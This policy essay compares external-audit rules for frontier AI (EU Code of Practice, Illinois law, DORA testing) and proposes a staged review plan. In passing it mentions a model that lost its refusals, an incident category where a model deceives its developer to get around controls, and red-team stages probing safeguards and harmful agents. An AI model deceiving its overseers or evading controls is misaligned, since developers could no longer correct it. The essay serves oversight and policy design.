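The lighter tests need not meet the detailed standards in the code's third appendix. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this appendix contains the requirement to use independent external evaluators. The company can therefore run the earlier checks alone and must use outside evaluators mainly around the launch.

According to the same article, a company does not need external evaluators if it can't appoint a qualified one, or if its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the code. The first exemption is understandable when evaluators are scarce, but it gives a company little reason to search hard. The second rests partly on similar benchmark performance, which can be a poor guide to safety. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's scores for biology knowledge did not reveal its lost refusals.

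EU officials are still working out who should count as a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, describes a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission's AI Office presented it to experts from 19 organisations in July and says its views may change. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to only five to 15 companies.

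From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) requires some developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. It is unclear whether a sales partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would count as a financial interest.

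The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The law firm DLA Piper's briefing *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

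A yearly audit is a poor way to inform a release because it may arrive many months after the launch, though it can still reveal weak internal controls in time for the next model. The law does not require outside testing before a release, but a large developer must then summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved, so readers will learn if there were none.

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms can already do the work. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. TechNet has a point, since an auditor can't objectively check a framework's promise to prevent "meaningful uplift". But AI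 companies write the frameworks, so they could remove much of the subjectivity by writing clearer ones.

Penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to DLA Piper. That is too little to deter a company that expects to earn far more from a launch.

The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require an outside investigation, and it defines these incidents narrowly. If nobody is hurt and the damage is below $1 billion, an incident counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

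Event-based triggers fit AI development better in one respect, because they start a review when something changes. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes a specification from ETSI, a European standards body, under which an assessment can start on a schedule or after a model update, a shift in the data or an unusual drop in performance. Software collects the evidence and compares it with fixed thresholds, and the next cycle checks whether a repair worked. This is an inexpensive way to detect changes, but it measures only what someone has defined in advance, and the company may choose to assess itself. It would work best as a trigger for outside review.

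The simplest rule comes from finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires certain financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers. Cyberday's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* reproduces the rule that firms using internal testers must hire external ones for every third test. Banks that the EU classifies as significant may use only external testers.

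A company can't avoid the third test by arguing that its own staff have found nothing. But according to FMA's *Digital operational resilience testing*, a page by the Austrian financial regulator, critical firms are expected to run such a test every three years, so up to nine years could pass between external tests, which is far too long for AI. An AI developer could instead apply the rotation to models and major updates, which come much more often. Under rotation alone, outsiders could still end up testing a trivial update while staff test the next large jump in capability, so rotation works better as a minimum.

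Another DORA rule supports outside review of test plans. Threat intelligence providers, who supply information about likely attackers and their methods, must always come from outside the firm, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. So even when a firm's staff carry out the attack, they depend on an outsider's view of what a real attacker would do. The equivalent for AI would be to let staff run many of the tests but give outsiders a say in the threat models.

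The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. DLA Piper found in July 2026 that Illinois had the only American AI law that requires third-party audits. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme.

An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary federal review process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the government sets a classified threshold for hacking ability and asks developers for up to 30 days with any model above it before they first release the model to trusted partners. This timing is good because the review comes before even a limited release. But the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it.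 The Federation recommends adding federally funded research centres as outside assessors, because a government body that assesses its own work can have blind spots too.

### A staged plan

The plan below is for a large developer that runs its model on its own servers. It ties reviews to events, so that they happen close to decisions, and sets a yearly minimum in case the developer never declares an event. The times are estimates based on evaluators' published assessments and should change as better records appear.

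A smaller developer could keep the review of the test plan and a short check before release, and add the other reviews if its model proves unusually capable. A developer that plans to publish its model's weights should move review time from the later stages to the release.

Before the work at each stage starts, the developer and the evaluator should agree in writing on what would count as a bad result. The evaluator should be free to publish its findings, apart from details that would help an attacker or reveal genuine trade secrets. If the developer decides to go ahead despite a bad result, a senior employee should record the reasons and send them to the board.

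| Stage | Question | Tester | Access | Time | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and test plan, before the main tests | Would this plan reveal a serious problem, and would anyone act on it? | Two or three independent specialists in the main risks | Draft plan, threat models, results from earlier models | 1–2 weeks | The developer revises the plan or publishes its reasons for keeping it |
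| Internal deployment, before agents get wide permissions | Would the company notice and stop a harmful agent? | Embedded evaluators | Live monitoring, permissions, logs and staff | About 3 weeks, then at least once a year | Permissions stay narrow until a retest succeeds |
| Choice of safeguards, on a prototype | Can attackers get past each layer of protection? | Specialists in each risk, then an invited bounty | Versions with individual safeguards switched off; fine-tuning where the developer claims an ability is missing | 1–2 months | Repair and retest, or access for fewer customers |
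| Release | Does the final version meet the agreed thresholds, and did the repairs work? | A third party that the developer does not control | The release candidate in several configurations | Up to 20 business days, less if the evaluator has tested earlier versions | Delay, or a limited release with stronger protections |
| Major update, plus a few minor ones chosen at random | Do the earlier results still apply? | The previous evaluator, with a different one every third time | The updated product and a list of changes | 2–3 days; longer if results have shifted | The developer holds or reverses the update and repeats the relevant stage |
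| After a serious incident | What caused it, and do the fixes work? | A team that did not approve the system beforehand | Full records, the models involved, staff and training data | Starts within days and lasts until the evaluator can answer both questions | The affected work stays paused until outsiders have checked the fixes |
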